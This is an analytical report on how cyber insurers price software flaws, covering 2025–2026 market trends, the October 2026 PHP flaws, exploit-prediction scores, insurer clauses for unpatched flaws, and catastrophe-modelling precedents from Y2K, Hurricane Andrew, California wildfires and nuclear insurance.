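Premium totals are a poor guide to prices. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the US domestic market grew from $2.75 billion in 2020 to nearly $7.5 billion in 2025. But Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*, which summarises AM Best's analysis, attributes the apparent growth in 2025 to the insurer Beazley moving a block of business from an offshore company to the US. Premium would otherwise have been roughly flat that year.

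US cyber insurance prices were flat in Marsh's index in the third quarter of 2026, ending a run of declines, according to Hemenway (2026) in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*. Worldwide, they fell by 4%, the thirteenth consecutive drop. That was a smaller fall than the 7% reported for the last quarter of 2025 in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026).

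Other measures are less encouraging for insurers. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Commercial Property Premium Decreases of 6.2% Drive Overall Soft Q3* that brokers surveyed by the Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers still saw lower cyber premiums in the third quarter. Sources also disagree about earlier in the year. Risk & Insurance, drawing on AM Best, places the steepest US cuts in late 2025 and early 2026, but Serena France-Hayhurst of Marsh described US prices in early 2026 as close to flat. The measures may differ because brokers have different clients, and because a survey of brokers is not the same as an index of one broker's renewals. US prices have probably levelled off or nearly so, but none of these measures shows them rising.

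The levelling off fits an ordinary response to losses. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) links it to higher loss ratios and to buyers finding reductions harder to win. Concern about flaws could also have contributed, since Marsh reports closer scrutiny of risks connected with AI, suppliers and ransomware. The timing doesn't show whether it did, because US declines in Marsh's index were already small in 2025, before most of the new flaws appeared.

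Insurers may also be responding through policy terms. Snape (2026), in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, warns that low premiums may be hiding exclusions and lower limits for firms that depend on outside technology. If so, a price index would not capture all of insurers' response. But Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel calls cyber cover "broader than ever" in Dyson's (2026) S&P Global article, and Marsh's clients could generally get better terms. Both accounts could be right if insurers are adding new kinds of cover while limiting their exposure to shared suppliers.

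### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell are a better test of how quickly insurance prices respond than the yearly count of disclosed flaws, because they were serious, widespread and attacked almost immediately. They let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and PHP runs on roughly 70% of websites whose server language is known.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
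|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon sees the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 21 October | PHP's maintainers release patches; attack attempts surge within hours |
| 23 October | PHP's maintainers disclose a third flaw, which can affect patched servers with an unusual setup |
| 26 October | CISA adds the first two flaws to its list of exploited flaws |
| 2 November | Coalition explains why it expects claims weeks after the first attacks |
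| 4 November | Hinton reports that claims have not arrived in volume |

Attack attempts soon reached the millions, according to CyberCube's figures in Howard (2026), *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*. Yet two weeks after the patches, there had been few claims. Hinton reports that Tiago Henriques of Coalition attributes this to how much harder it is to take control of a server, which can take weeks or months, than to crash it. An exploit built for one version of PHP often fails on another, and the vulnerable servers Coalition found were running dozens of versions. Insurers usually don't hear about a successful break-in until the intruder steals data or demands a ransom.

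CyberCube's William Altman agreed that most of the exploit code in circulation didn't work. But OffSec, which sells security training, reported that researchers had already found ways past the main technical obstacle, and that a team at the security company Wiz had used AI to do in a week what once took top specialists months. The flaws can also leak passwords from a server's memory, and an attacker with a password doesn't need a working exploit. OffSec and Coalition, which sells both insurance and monitoring, each have some commercial interest in the threat, but they agree on most of the technical facts.

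AM Best expects claims to keep arriving for a long time, because some attackers may wait before using their access and lawsuits take time. Two weeks with few claims are therefore weak evidence of low risk, especially since firms often report breaches months late.

An insurer had good reason to react well before the first claim. By 26 October it had official confirmation of attacks, and it could identify many of the servers at risk if it scanned its customers, as Coalition was doing. But policies already in force kept their prices, and Marsh's third-quarter index covers renewals before the patches came out. Any effect on market prices could appear in the fourth-quarter figures at the earliest, and only among firms that renewed after the disclosure.

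Patching is also harder than the timeline suggests. Only about a third of identifiable PHP installations ran versions covered by the fixes. The rest would need an upgrade first, which can break a website that relies on old features. Some firms have PHP inside products they cannot repair themselves, and may not know it is there. A surcharge that justifies installing a free patch might be far too small to justify replacing an old system.

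### Why prices fell

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the falling prices. If insurers have more capital than they can profitably use, prices should fall in many kinds of insurance at once, as they did. Marsh's index of all commercial insurance fell for nine straight quarters through the third quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, property prices fell 10%, more than cyber prices did. The Council's survey showed decreases in nine lines of business, and brokers reported that insurers had become more willing to compromise on price.

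Premiums can rise despite competition. In the same survey, commercial motor insurance premiums rose for the 61st consecutive quarter. Competing insurers can evidently charge more for a risk when losses are persistent and every insurer sees them. Cyber losses have risen for only two years, from a low level, and new insurers have been keen to enter the market. Investors also took on some of the risk of extreme events, buying more than $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds in 2025.

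Better security may have helped lower prices. CRC Group's *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* (2026) credits more mature defences, moderating ransom payments and plentiful capital. The lower claim frequency among large companies and the smaller claims among small ones are consistent with this. But Verizon found that firms had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. Firms may have become better at limiting the damage from a break-in while falling behind on patches. Better damage control would justify lower prices for ransomware cover, but it would offer little reassurance if many flaws became easy to exploit at once.

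Some insurers doubt that more flaws will mean more losses. Jim Williamson, chief executive of the insurer Everest, told a conference in June that AI had left cyber risk in "the same arms race we were before AI". According to *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026), he argued that the alarming demonstrations of Anthropic's Mythos model involved targets with no defences, and that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. Burgess also saw little sign by mid-2026 that AI agents were exploiting flaws on a large scale, and said AI had so far affected claims mostly through more convincing fraud. Both spoke before the PHP flaws.

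This doubt explains why insurers didn't raise prices in response to the surge in flaws, but not why they cut them, since an unchanged risk is a reason to leave prices alone. Competition pushed prices down, and the doubt gave insurers one less reason to resist. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was warning that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold, but *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the warnings had not yet affected cyber insurance prices.

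Large attacks have had little effect on prices when insurers didn't bear the cost. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for more than a month. Dyson reports that it and other prominent attacks that year did not raise prices, partly because some of the victims had little or no insurance. The victims' losses did little to reduce insurers' profits. An insurer that priced directly from evidence of risk would learn almost as much from an uninsured attack as from an insured one.

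### Profitable overall, uneven between firms

Insurers can reply that their methods have worked. They recovered from the ransomware losses within about two years, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes the sector as broadly profitable even after more than two years of price cuts. France-Hayhurst told Dyson that prices were still above their pre-2019 level and that insurers still considered them sufficient. With a loss ratio of 53% and the same assumed expenses of 30%, claims could rise by almost a third before claims and expenses exceeded premiums.

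This is a serious argument for waiting. An insurer that had added a surcharge for every alarming flaw since 2023 would probably have lost customers without avoiding many claims. But insurers' margins are shrinking. Carlo Ramadoro of the broker Lockton told Insurance Times (2026) that prices were "nearing the lower end of sustainability", after premiums fell 11% in 2025 while incidents rose 20%. And a single year of heavy losses from a shared cause could cost insurers more than they earned over several profitable years.

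It is also hard to tell from an insurer's overall profit whether each firm pays the right price. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, half with a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million claim and half with a 3% chance because they patch slowly. Expected claims are $20,000 a year for each careful firm and $60,000 for each careless one. If the insurer charges every firm $40,000 plus expenses, it collects exactly enough to cover the whole group, but a careless firm that halves its risk gets no reduction in its premium.

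In theory, a competitor could win the careful firms by offering them a lower price, which would eventually force the first insurer to price the two groups separately. Some of this is happening. Lockton's *Pricing stabilizing, innovating accelerating* forecasts price increases for buyers with weak controls or poor loss histories, even though the market remains favorable to most buyers. David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that future rises would depend on the policyholder's own risk, but his example was higher prices for whole industries under attack, which is still pricing by sector.

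Fred Eslami of AM Best says in *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* that large companies with sophisticated security have for several years moved some or all of their cyber risk into captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. They may have done so because outside insurers charged them too much for their risk, but firms also use captives to keep underwriting profit or to obtain cover they can't buy elsewhere. The NAIC's figures are harder to interpret as a result, because the loss ratio leaves out a group that probably has relatively few claims.

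In 2025, the cyber loss ratio was 88% at Berkshire Hathaway, 74% at QBE and 16% at Beazley. The gap may hint that some insurers are better at choosing and pricing customers, but it could also come from luck, a different mix of policies or, in Beazley's case, the business it had just moved to the US. A researcher would need individual prices to find out whether an unpatched firm pays more than a similar patched one. Repeating Romanosky and colleagues' study would be less informative now that surplus lines insurers collect most US cyber premium.

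## What a disclosed flaw predicts, and how policies use it

Insurers cut the price of cyber insurance while the number of published flaws more than doubled. They may have been right to do so, because attackers never use most flaws, and an insurer that waits for claims before raising prices avoids charging for flaws that never lead to claims. But firms that leave flaws open for a long time claim more often than firms that patch quickly, and insurers can see some of this difference from outside the firm. So far, insurers have used this information mainly to decide whom to cover and what the cover includes, and only rarely to set the price.

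### How many flaws attackers use

Garrity's figure for the share of published flaws that attackers used fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number used. In the latest half-year, the number published rose by 45% and the number used by 10%. Attackers have shown no special interest in flaws that researchers find with AI. They were known to have used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%.

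The 1.4% covers flaws of different ages, so tracking the flaws published in a single year is more informative. VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers used barely 1% of those disclosed in 2025. It added 884 flaws to its list that year, and 47.7% of them had 2025 identifiers, which is about 420 out of more than 48,000. The share will rise as attackers use more of these flaws in later years, but it would have to rise a lot before a typical flaw became a likely source of claims.

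Other counts differ because they define exploitation differently. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that sensors around the world had recorded attacks on 6.4% of all published flaws between mid-2016 and the end of 2022. That count includes failed attempts and attempts on systems that did not have the flaw. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, used a much narrower definition, counting only flaws that CISA listed as exploited. Of the 38,368 flaws published in 2025 that CISA had not listed within 30 days, it listed only 40, or 0.1%, over the following 180 days. It had already listed 92 others by day 30. A flaw that CISA does not list in the first month will therefore probably stay off the list for at least the next six.

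These figures are a strong reason to wait, because an insurer that added a surcharge for each new flaw would nearly always be charging for one that never led to a claim. Even when attackers use a flaw, a claim follows only if they reach a particular insured firm, get past its other defences and do more damage than its retention covers.

The case is weaker for a firm with many open flaws. Suppose a company has 20, and each has a 1% chance of being attacked somewhere in the world in the next month. If the chances are independent, there is an 18% chance that attackers will use at least one of them. Most of these attacks will hit other firms. But if the company always has 20 open flaws, the same 18% chance recurs every month, and an insurer could charge it for habitually leaving flaws open without knowing which one attackers will use.

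### How well scores pick out the dangerous flaws

An insurer could avoid most false alarms if it knew which flaws attackers were going to use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was designed to predict this, unlike the severity score, CVSS. EPSS is run by FIRST, an association of security response teams, and each day it estimates the probability that someone will attack each published flaw within the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model uses the flaw's age, its vendor, the words in its description, online mentions and any published attack code. It doesn't include a particular firm's defences or how much damage an attack would do, so an insurer would have to add both.

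The third option is a list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA's list dates from November 2021, and US federal agencies have to fix each flaw on it by a set date. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that CISA's staff update the list by hand, usually on working days, so a flaw that attackers start using over a weekend can appear two or three days late. The list also doesn't rank its entries.

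Jacobs and colleagues, who developed EPSS, compared these methods on all 192,035 flaws published by the end of 2022. They took each flaw's status on 1 December 2022 and checked whether the sensors detected attacks on it over the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to patch | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of chosen flaws that came under attack | Share of attacked flaws that the rule chose |
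|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| On CISA's list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

EPSS did far better than the severity score on both measures. CISA's list was fairly accurate but missed most of the flaws under attack, and it still misses many. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's decoy servers recorded attacks using 61 of the flaws that became known as exploited in early 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

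The test was easier than the one an insurer faces with a new flaw. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 flaws in that month, out of 12,243 on which the sensors had recorded attacks in six and a half years. Most of them must have been old targets, and it is not hard to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw they have used for years.

Martinuz and Ceravolo ran a harder test, using only flaws that were 30 days old and that CISA had not yet listed. They selected the 5% with the highest EPSS scores and the 5% with the highest severity scores. Of the 40 flaws from 2025 that CISA later listed, 16 were in the EPSS selection, 5 were in the severity selection, and 21 were in neither. In the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS selection contained 3 of 11 and the severity selection contained 4, which is too few to say which was better. EPSS can therefore considerably improve the odds of picking a flaw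 that CISA will later list, but an insurer that relied on it would have missed more than half of those flaws, and over 99% of the flaws it selected would not have reached CISA's list in the following six months.

Another weakness of basing prices on severity scores is that many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws selected by severity scored 9.8, and publication date determined which flaws with that score were included. An insurer with a surcharge for scores of 9.8 and above would treat all of these flaws alike.

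Scores also change faster than annual policies do. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published on 19 December 2025 that had an EPSS probability of 3.5% a week later. By mid-January the probability was 64%, while the severity score had dropped from 9.9 to 8.8 because it now came from a different assessor. CISA listed the flaw in March. An insurer that renewed a policy just after Christmas would have seen a small probability of attack and then had to wait a year to change the price.

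### Whether risky firms claim more often

An insurer that can tell which firms are likely to be harmed by an attack doesn't need to know which flaw the attackers will use. There is little peer-reviewed evidence on whether insurers can tell this, and the research with the most claims data comes from companies that sell insurance or security ratings.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the best attempt to establish cause and effect. It uses a compulsory Israeli government survey that asked firms about 20 security measures and any attacks they had to handle in the past year. In a simple comparison of the answers, firms with more protection reported more attacks, because many firms buy protection after an attack and attractive targets buy more of it.

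To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used a government security directive from 2017. Among 993 firms, they compared those that said they had fully implemented it with those that knew about it but had not, and used the difference to estimate the effect of security measures adopted before the attacks. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic measures, including keeping software up to date, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

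That estimate may be too high. Firms that had implemented the directive used an average of 15.8 of the 20 measures, and 42% of them had handled an attack. The other firms used 14.7 on average, and 49% had handled one. The method attributes the gap in attacks to the extra measures, after allowing for factors such as size and sector. If firms that follow government directives are also more careful in ways the survey didn't ask about, that care would explain some of the gap. Incidents are also a poor measure of claims, since the survey counted attempted attacks and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported any harm.

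*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents, 11 of them from industry. How quickly firms patch was consistently the second-best predictor of incidents, after attack surface, which is how much of a firm's technology outsiders can reach. The article was peer-reviewed, but Woods and Seymour both work at Coalition, and the most relevant numbers come from company reports. In Coalition's own data, policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim.

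A 33% difference is modest but could still matter. The distribution company from earlier had a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million claim. An increase of a third would add about $6,700 to its expected claims, slightly more than the $6,000 cost of installing the patch. If the insurer passed on the full amount in its premium, patching would be just about worthwhile.

In the largest published study, *Scanning the Horizon* (2024), the broker Gallagher Re matched the ratings firm Bitsight's outside scans of 62,000 companies with more than 1,000 claims. When companies were ranked by the scans alone, the worst fifth were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the best fifth. Adding facts such as revenue and sector raised this to 6.93 times. Patching speed was the most useful of the traditional scan measures and the strongest predictor of ransomware claims.

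Gallagher Re also estimates that an insurer could have lowered its loss ratio by about 16%, for example from 60% to 50%, by dropping the worst fifth of companies. If those companies paid a fifth of the premiums, their loss ratio must have been about twice that of the others. Existing prices therefore had not fully accounted for their extra risk.

The broker sells tools based on this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to find that scans work. But it did not share its claims data with Bitsight, and it reports some results that are unfavorable to such tools. The scans could barely distinguish between companies in the better four-fifths, so they would do little to help a firm with excellent security show an underwriter that it is safer than a decent one. Companies whose email filter was visible from outside seemed to file claims more often, perhaps because visibility is a sign of a badly configured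 filter. Revenue remained the best single predictor of claims.

A company's size can easily obscure the effect of its security in such data. In a study of web hosting companies that Woods and Seymour cite, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Whether slow patching causes claims or is merely common among careless firms matters a great deal for safety but little for setting a price. If slow patching is only a symptom, a firm that patches faster to earn a discount will look safer without becoming much safer, and patching speed will gradually stop predicting claims. Gandal and colleagues' results suggest that security measures prevent some incidents, but they decline to estimate the effect of any single measure, including patching.

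### A warning can be useful and usually wrong

Even a good scan will mostly flag firms that don't claim in a given year. Suppose 1% of firms claim each year, and a scan flags a tenth of firms, which are three times as likely to claim as the rest. Among 10,000 firms, about 100 will claim in a year. These will include about 25 of the 1,000 flagged firms (2.5%) and 75 of the other 9,000 (0.83%).

With claims of $2 million, the expected cost is $50,000 for a flagged firm and about $16,700 for an unflagged one, so the flag justifies tripling the part of the premium that covers claims. If expenses and profit add $15,000 to each, as they did for the distribution company, the full premiums are $65,000 and about $31,700. But 97.5% of the flagged firms will make no claim that year, and most of those will feel, with some justification, that they paid double for nothing.

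A low rate of exploitation therefore doesn't show that insurers should ignore flaws. Most smokers don't die in a given year, but life insurers still charge them more. The value of a flag for pricing depends on how far the flagged group's risk exceeds the average and how many firms are in the group. Coalition found that around 60% of its policyholders had at least one flaw with a severity score of 8 or more. If 1% of all firms claim, the risk in a group containing 60% of firms can't exceed 1.67%, even if every claim comes from that group. An insurer would need a narrower test, such as a year of slow patching, to identify firms with a higher risk.

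### Scans, required controls and alerts

Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) found that 32 of 34 cyber insurers used outside scanning in some way and 23 used it when deciding whether to offer cover. Few used it directly to set prices. Some insurers refused applicants whose systems allowed remote logins from the open internet, and others set lower limits for certain kinds of loss if part of the scan looked bad. A flaw could therefore lose a firm some or all of its cover, but it hardly affected the premiums of firms that passed.

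Insurers had some reason to hesitate before using scans to set prices. Five scanning companies often gave the same firm very different scores, and Gallagher Re found that most of the information they collected did not improve predictions of claims. A crude rule for refusing the worst applicants can tolerate errors of that size better than a pricing formula that sets a separate percentage for each firm.

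Scans over a whole year predicted claims better than a scan on a single day. In the 2024 study, the patching measure worked best as a predictor when it used a firm's lowest score in the past 12 months. An insurer with a year of scans can therefore spot a firm that patches only right before renewal.

The controls that insurers began to demand after the ransomware losses are a cruder tool, because a form usually records whether a firm has a control, not how well it works. According to Computer Weekly, insurers most often required multi-factor authentication, software that watches staff computers for intruders, and tighter management of administrators' accounts. The broker Marsh McLennan found that "hardening" (switching off unneeded features and closing other easy ways in) reduced risk more than these did. Woods and Seymour report that firms using it were 5.58 times less likely to claim. Multi-factor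 authentication came last of the 11 controls Marsh tested, although Microsoft found it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. One likely explanation is that firms that said they used it had protected most accounts but left a few open.

Of these tools, only alerts about serious new flaws work between renewals without changing the contract. *Why blanket exclusions for common vulnerabilities could harm cyber market* (DiSabatino, 2025) includes a case described by Tiago Henriques of the insurer Coalition. After a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software was disclosed, the company phoned affected customers and found that intruders had already broken into one customer's systems. Its team removed the intruders' access before they could steal data or lock any files.

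Many customers ignore such warnings. Gallagher Re found that even the best alert programmes got an active response from less than 25% of recipients. Coalition sends few alerts to avoid tiring its customers. In 2024 it issued about 5.5 urgent alerts a month, covering 0.15% of published flaws, and 90% of policyholders received none that year, according to Coalition's *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs*. But ignoring an alert usually costs a firm nothing until renewal.

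### Chubb's clause for neglected flaws

Chubb's "neglected software" clause gives firms a financial reason to patch promptly during the policy. Chubb was offering it in the US by October 2021 and in Denmark by February 2022. A firm's cover is unchanged for the first 45 days after a flaw appears in the US National Vulnerability Database. If the firm still hasn't patched the flaw by then, it bears a growing share of any loss that comes through it, with steps at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days, according to Chubb's brochure.

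The brochure gives the dates but no percentages, so the table below uses invented percentages. It shows what would happen to the distribution company if it had a $100,000 retention and a break-in through its file-transfer server cost $2.1 million.

| Days from publication to break-in | Company's share above the retention (invented) | Company pays | Chubb pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45 | 0% | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
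| 46 to 89 | 10% | $300,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 90 to 179 | 20% | $500,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 180 to 364 | 50% | $1,100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 365 or more | 80% | $1,700,000 | $400,000 |

If the intruders break in on day 120, the company pays the first $100,000 and a fifth of the remaining $2 million, for a total of $500,000. Under an ordinary policy it would have paid $100,000. A break-in by another route, such as a stolen password, would not affect its cover.

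The clause also gives the company a much stronger reason to patch before any break-in. With an ordinary policy, the company's own share of the extra risk from the open flaw was only $500 a year. With the clause, its share is about $3,700 in the first year if that risk, half a percentage point, is spread evenly over the year. That is still less than the $6,000 cost of patching. In the second year the company's share would be $8,500, so patching would save the company money. If the flaw added a full percentage point to the risk, patching would save money in the first year. Steeper percentages or a shorter grace period would also make patching worthwhile sooner.

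This arrangement avoids most of the pricing lag. Chubb doesn't need to estimate the chance of an attack, collect claims or wait for renewal, because the policy already contains the terms for future flaws. The arrangement also handles false alarms better than a surcharge would. One of the invented flaws that JFrog found in the official database could start the clock, but the firm would lose nothing, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. However, the clock doesn't start for a real flaw that never gets a CVE number.

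Attackers exploit many flaws before the grace period ends. Of the 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 191, or 39%, within 31 days of publication, according to Garrity's breakdown. A firm hit that early would have full cover whether or not it had tried to patch. But attackers often keep using a flaw for years, so the clause can still apply to later attacks using those 191. For another 30% of the flaws, the first known attack came more than a year after publication, when the clause is harshest.

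### Coalition's objection

Coalition argues that insurers should not restrict cover in this way. It mainly objects to a blunter clause than Chubb's, which it says one US insurer uses. That clause excludes any loss through a flaw with a severity score above 8 if the firm has not patched it within three weeks. In July 2025 there were 61,764 flaws with scores of 8 or more, and CISA listed only 732 of them, about 1.2%, as exploited. Henriques says such clauses force firms either to waste effort on thousands of harmless flaws or to risk having no cover when they need it.

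Coalition has a commercial interest in this argument, because it competes with the insurers that use these clauses and sells monitoring and support as the alternative. Its exploitation figures come from public lists, though, and other sources give similar shares.

The 1.2% figure is less damaging to the clauses than it looks, because a firm loses cover only if attackers come in through a flaw it left open. It can ignore harmless flaws without penalty if it guesses correctly which ones are harmless. In Jacobs and colleagues' test of ways to make that guess, a firm that patched every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have had to patch 58% of all flaws to cover 82% of those under attack. With EPSS, it could have covered the same share by patching 7%. But that test included many old and familiar targets. For new flaws, Martinuz and Ceravolo found that more than half of those CISA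 later listed were outside the top 5% on either score, so a careful firm with limited staff could still miss a flaw that attackers go on to use.

Coalition has a stronger case when it argues that patching is hard. Some firms cannot install a patch without breaking software they depend on, and may sensibly isolate the affected machine instead. A clause that counts only days would penalise them for it. Most firms also patch slowly. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which the median company fixed 15.5% of its open flaws each month. According to Moody's, the median company takes 87 days to fix half of its known exploited flaws. At a steady pace, about 70% would still be open when Chubb's 45 days ran out. For many small businesses, then, the clause would reduce cover more than it encouraged patching, at least until they found the staff or money to patch faster.

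Henriques also told DiSabatino that intruders often hide how they got in, which makes it difficult to blame a particular flaw. This could lead to long disputes over claims. But courts usually expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, so uncertainty about how an intruder got in may weaken the clause more often than it hurts the customer. That could also discourage firms from keeping good records or looking for their own flaws, a problem discussed in a later section.

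Coalition prefers rewards. Its policies can reduce a firm's retention over three years if the firm makes no claims and takes steps such as fixing critical flaws within 30 days of being told about them. That deadline is shorter than Chubb's, but it applies to flaws that Coalition has identified as dangerous, so it avoids much of the wasted effort that Coalition complains about.

The reward is small, however. For a firm with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, removing a $100,000 retention is worth about $1,000 a year. It also removes the part of the loss that gave the firm a financial reason to be careful. Chubb's clause puts far more money at stake. A better version might combine the two approaches by starting the clock only when the insurer notifies the firm of a dangerous flaw, and by accepting other defences where a patch would break something. The insurer would then have to choose which flaws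 to flag, and firms would have a reason to answer its alerts.

### The year-2000 bug

Insurers have acted on a known flaw before it caused losses, most clearly with the year-2000 bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s insurers knew about the flaw and when it would take effect, but they had no past claims from which to price it.

Insurers responded mainly through policy wording. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for US insurers, prepared exclusions for date-related failures that insurers could add to general liability policies. Insurers also sent customers questionnaires about their repair work. Some firms tried to make their insurers pay for the repairs. The telephone company GTE sued its property insurers to recover its repair costs, and a federal appeals court ruled for the insurers in 2004.

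The bug was unusually easy for insurers to act on early. It had a fixed date, needed no attacker and affected nearly every business at once, so insurers could expect any claims to arrive together. An ordinary software flaw has none of these features, and an insurer that excluded every new one would soon have little coverage left to sell.

An exclusion also spared insurers from estimating the risk. Firms bore the whole cost of a failure, so they had the same financial reason to repair their systems as if they had no insurance. But a blanket exclusion treated a firm that had spent millions on repairs the same as one that had done nothing. Serious failures were rare in January 2000, and people still disagree about how far the repairs prevented them and how far the danger had been exaggerated. Insurers' claims records could not settle the question, because the insurers had excluded many of the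 losses that would have provided evidence.

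## Pricing catastrophes that have no record of losses

Insurers mostly excluded losses from the year-2000 bug. But they sell cover against hurricanes, reactor accidents and other losses so rare that claims records are little help, and they price much of it by simulating how the losses would occur. An insurer that could do the same for flaws in AI models could change its prices without waiting for claims. Past attempts at this kind of pricing have had mixed results, and some apparent successes are hard to distinguish from luck.

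### The four parts of a catastrophe model

The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) divides a catastrophe model into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial conditions. The hazard part is a catalogue of simulated events. According to the NAIC, each event in a hurricane model has a strength, size, path and yearly probability. Exposure is the insured property and its location. "Vulnerability" here means the share of a property's value that an event of a given force would destroy, not a software flaw. The financial part applies the policy terms to calculate what the insurer pays.

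Suppose the distribution company has a $10 million warehouse near the coast, insured with a $500,000 retention and a $2 million limit. One storm in the catalogue has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $3 million of damage, or 30% of the warehouse's value. The insurer would pay the full $2 million limit, so this storm adds $20,000 a year to its expected claims. If a stronger roof halved the damage to $1.5 million, the insurer would pay $1 million and the storm would add only $10,000 a year. The insurer could therefore offer a discount for the roof without having paid a storm claim, provided the modellers had included roof strength and estimated its effect correctly.

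Repeating this for every event and every property gives a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. Insurers often state this chance as a return period. In the example from AIR Worldwide's *About Catastrophe Models*, a 20-year loss is the amount that losses have a 5% chance of exceeding in any year. The table gives a very small catalogue of independent events for an imaginary insurer.

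| Event | Yearly chance | Insurer's loss | Chance of an event at least this costly in a year | Added to expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small storm | 10% | $10 million | 14.8% | $1 million |
| Medium storm | 4% | $50 million | 5.3% | $2 million |
| Large storm | 1% | $200 million | 1.4% | $2 million |
| Extreme storm | 0.4% | $500 million | 0.4% | $2 million |

The insurer needs $7 million a year for claims, and $4 million of that is for the two largest storms. But it has an 87% chance of going ten years without either of them. In such a decade, its claims would average about $3 million a year. If it based its prices on those claims, it would collect less than half of what it needs.

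### Hurricane Andrew

Florida's insurers made roughly this mistake before Hurricane Andrew struck in August 1992. Their recent claims came from a quarter of a century in which few strong hurricanes had hit the state. Developers had built heavily along the coast over the same period, so there was more to destroy than when many of those claims were made.

Insurers knew that recent losses could mislead them, and some estimated their worst case by doubling the largest past loss, a rule of thumb described in The Actuary's *Insights*. Hurricane Hugo had cost insurers about $4 billion in 1989, so the rule would have suggested a worst case of around $8 billion. Hurricane Andrew cost them about $16 billion, and several insurers failed. A few firms had been building catastrophe models since the 1980s, but most insurers had largely ignored the models. After Andrew, they became a standard tool.

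Hurricane modellers lacked claims, but they could estimate the hazard from about a century of storm records and the damage from engineering studies of how roofs and walls fail in high winds. Modellers of newer risks often have neither kind of evidence.

### California's wildfire averages

California required insurers to base the catastrophe part of their overall homeowners rates on average losses over at least 20 years. It kept this requirement for wildfire long after insurers elsewhere had adopted models for hurricanes. Trout notes that specialist insurers used catastrophe models first, and that regulators have only gradually accepted them in the ordinary licensed market. In 2024, California's regulator proposed allowing them for wildfire, and it completed the rule that December.

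A 20-year average responds slowly to rising risk. If expected wildfire claims rise from $100 to $300 per home a year, the average will typically be only $150 after five years. It responds just as slowly to improvements. If every homeowner in the state cut expected losses by 40%, the average would fall by about 2% in the first year. A single town's efforts would make no visible difference.

Individual owners still had some reward for making their homes safer. Insurers could charge different prices for different homes, and from 2022 the state required them to offer discounts for measures such as fire-resistant roofs and cleared ground. But these discounts only changed how total premiums were divided among homeowners, and the total was still based on past losses. An insurer that thought the total too low could stop selling policies in risky areas, and several large insurers did cut back. The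 discounts did not help homeowners who could not find an insurer.

Under the new rule, wildfire models must also account for safety measures, and insurers that use the models are expected to sell more policies in high-risk areas. This could give owners a larger and quicker reward for such measures, but only for those the modellers chose to include.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had to price a new technology with hardly any claims and potentially enormous losses. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required utilities to carry insurance, limited their liability and committed the government to covering losses beyond what insurers would pay. The insurers pooled their resources, and their successor organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, still covers US plants.

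The pool's engineers inspect plants from design through operation, partly to gather information for setting rates, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety*. Trout reports that they turn their findings into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium, so a badly run plant can pay more before it has an accident. The factor tends to agree with reports by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. This suggests that the factor reflects real differences in safety between plants, although there have been too few accidents to test whether any of the three measures predicts them.

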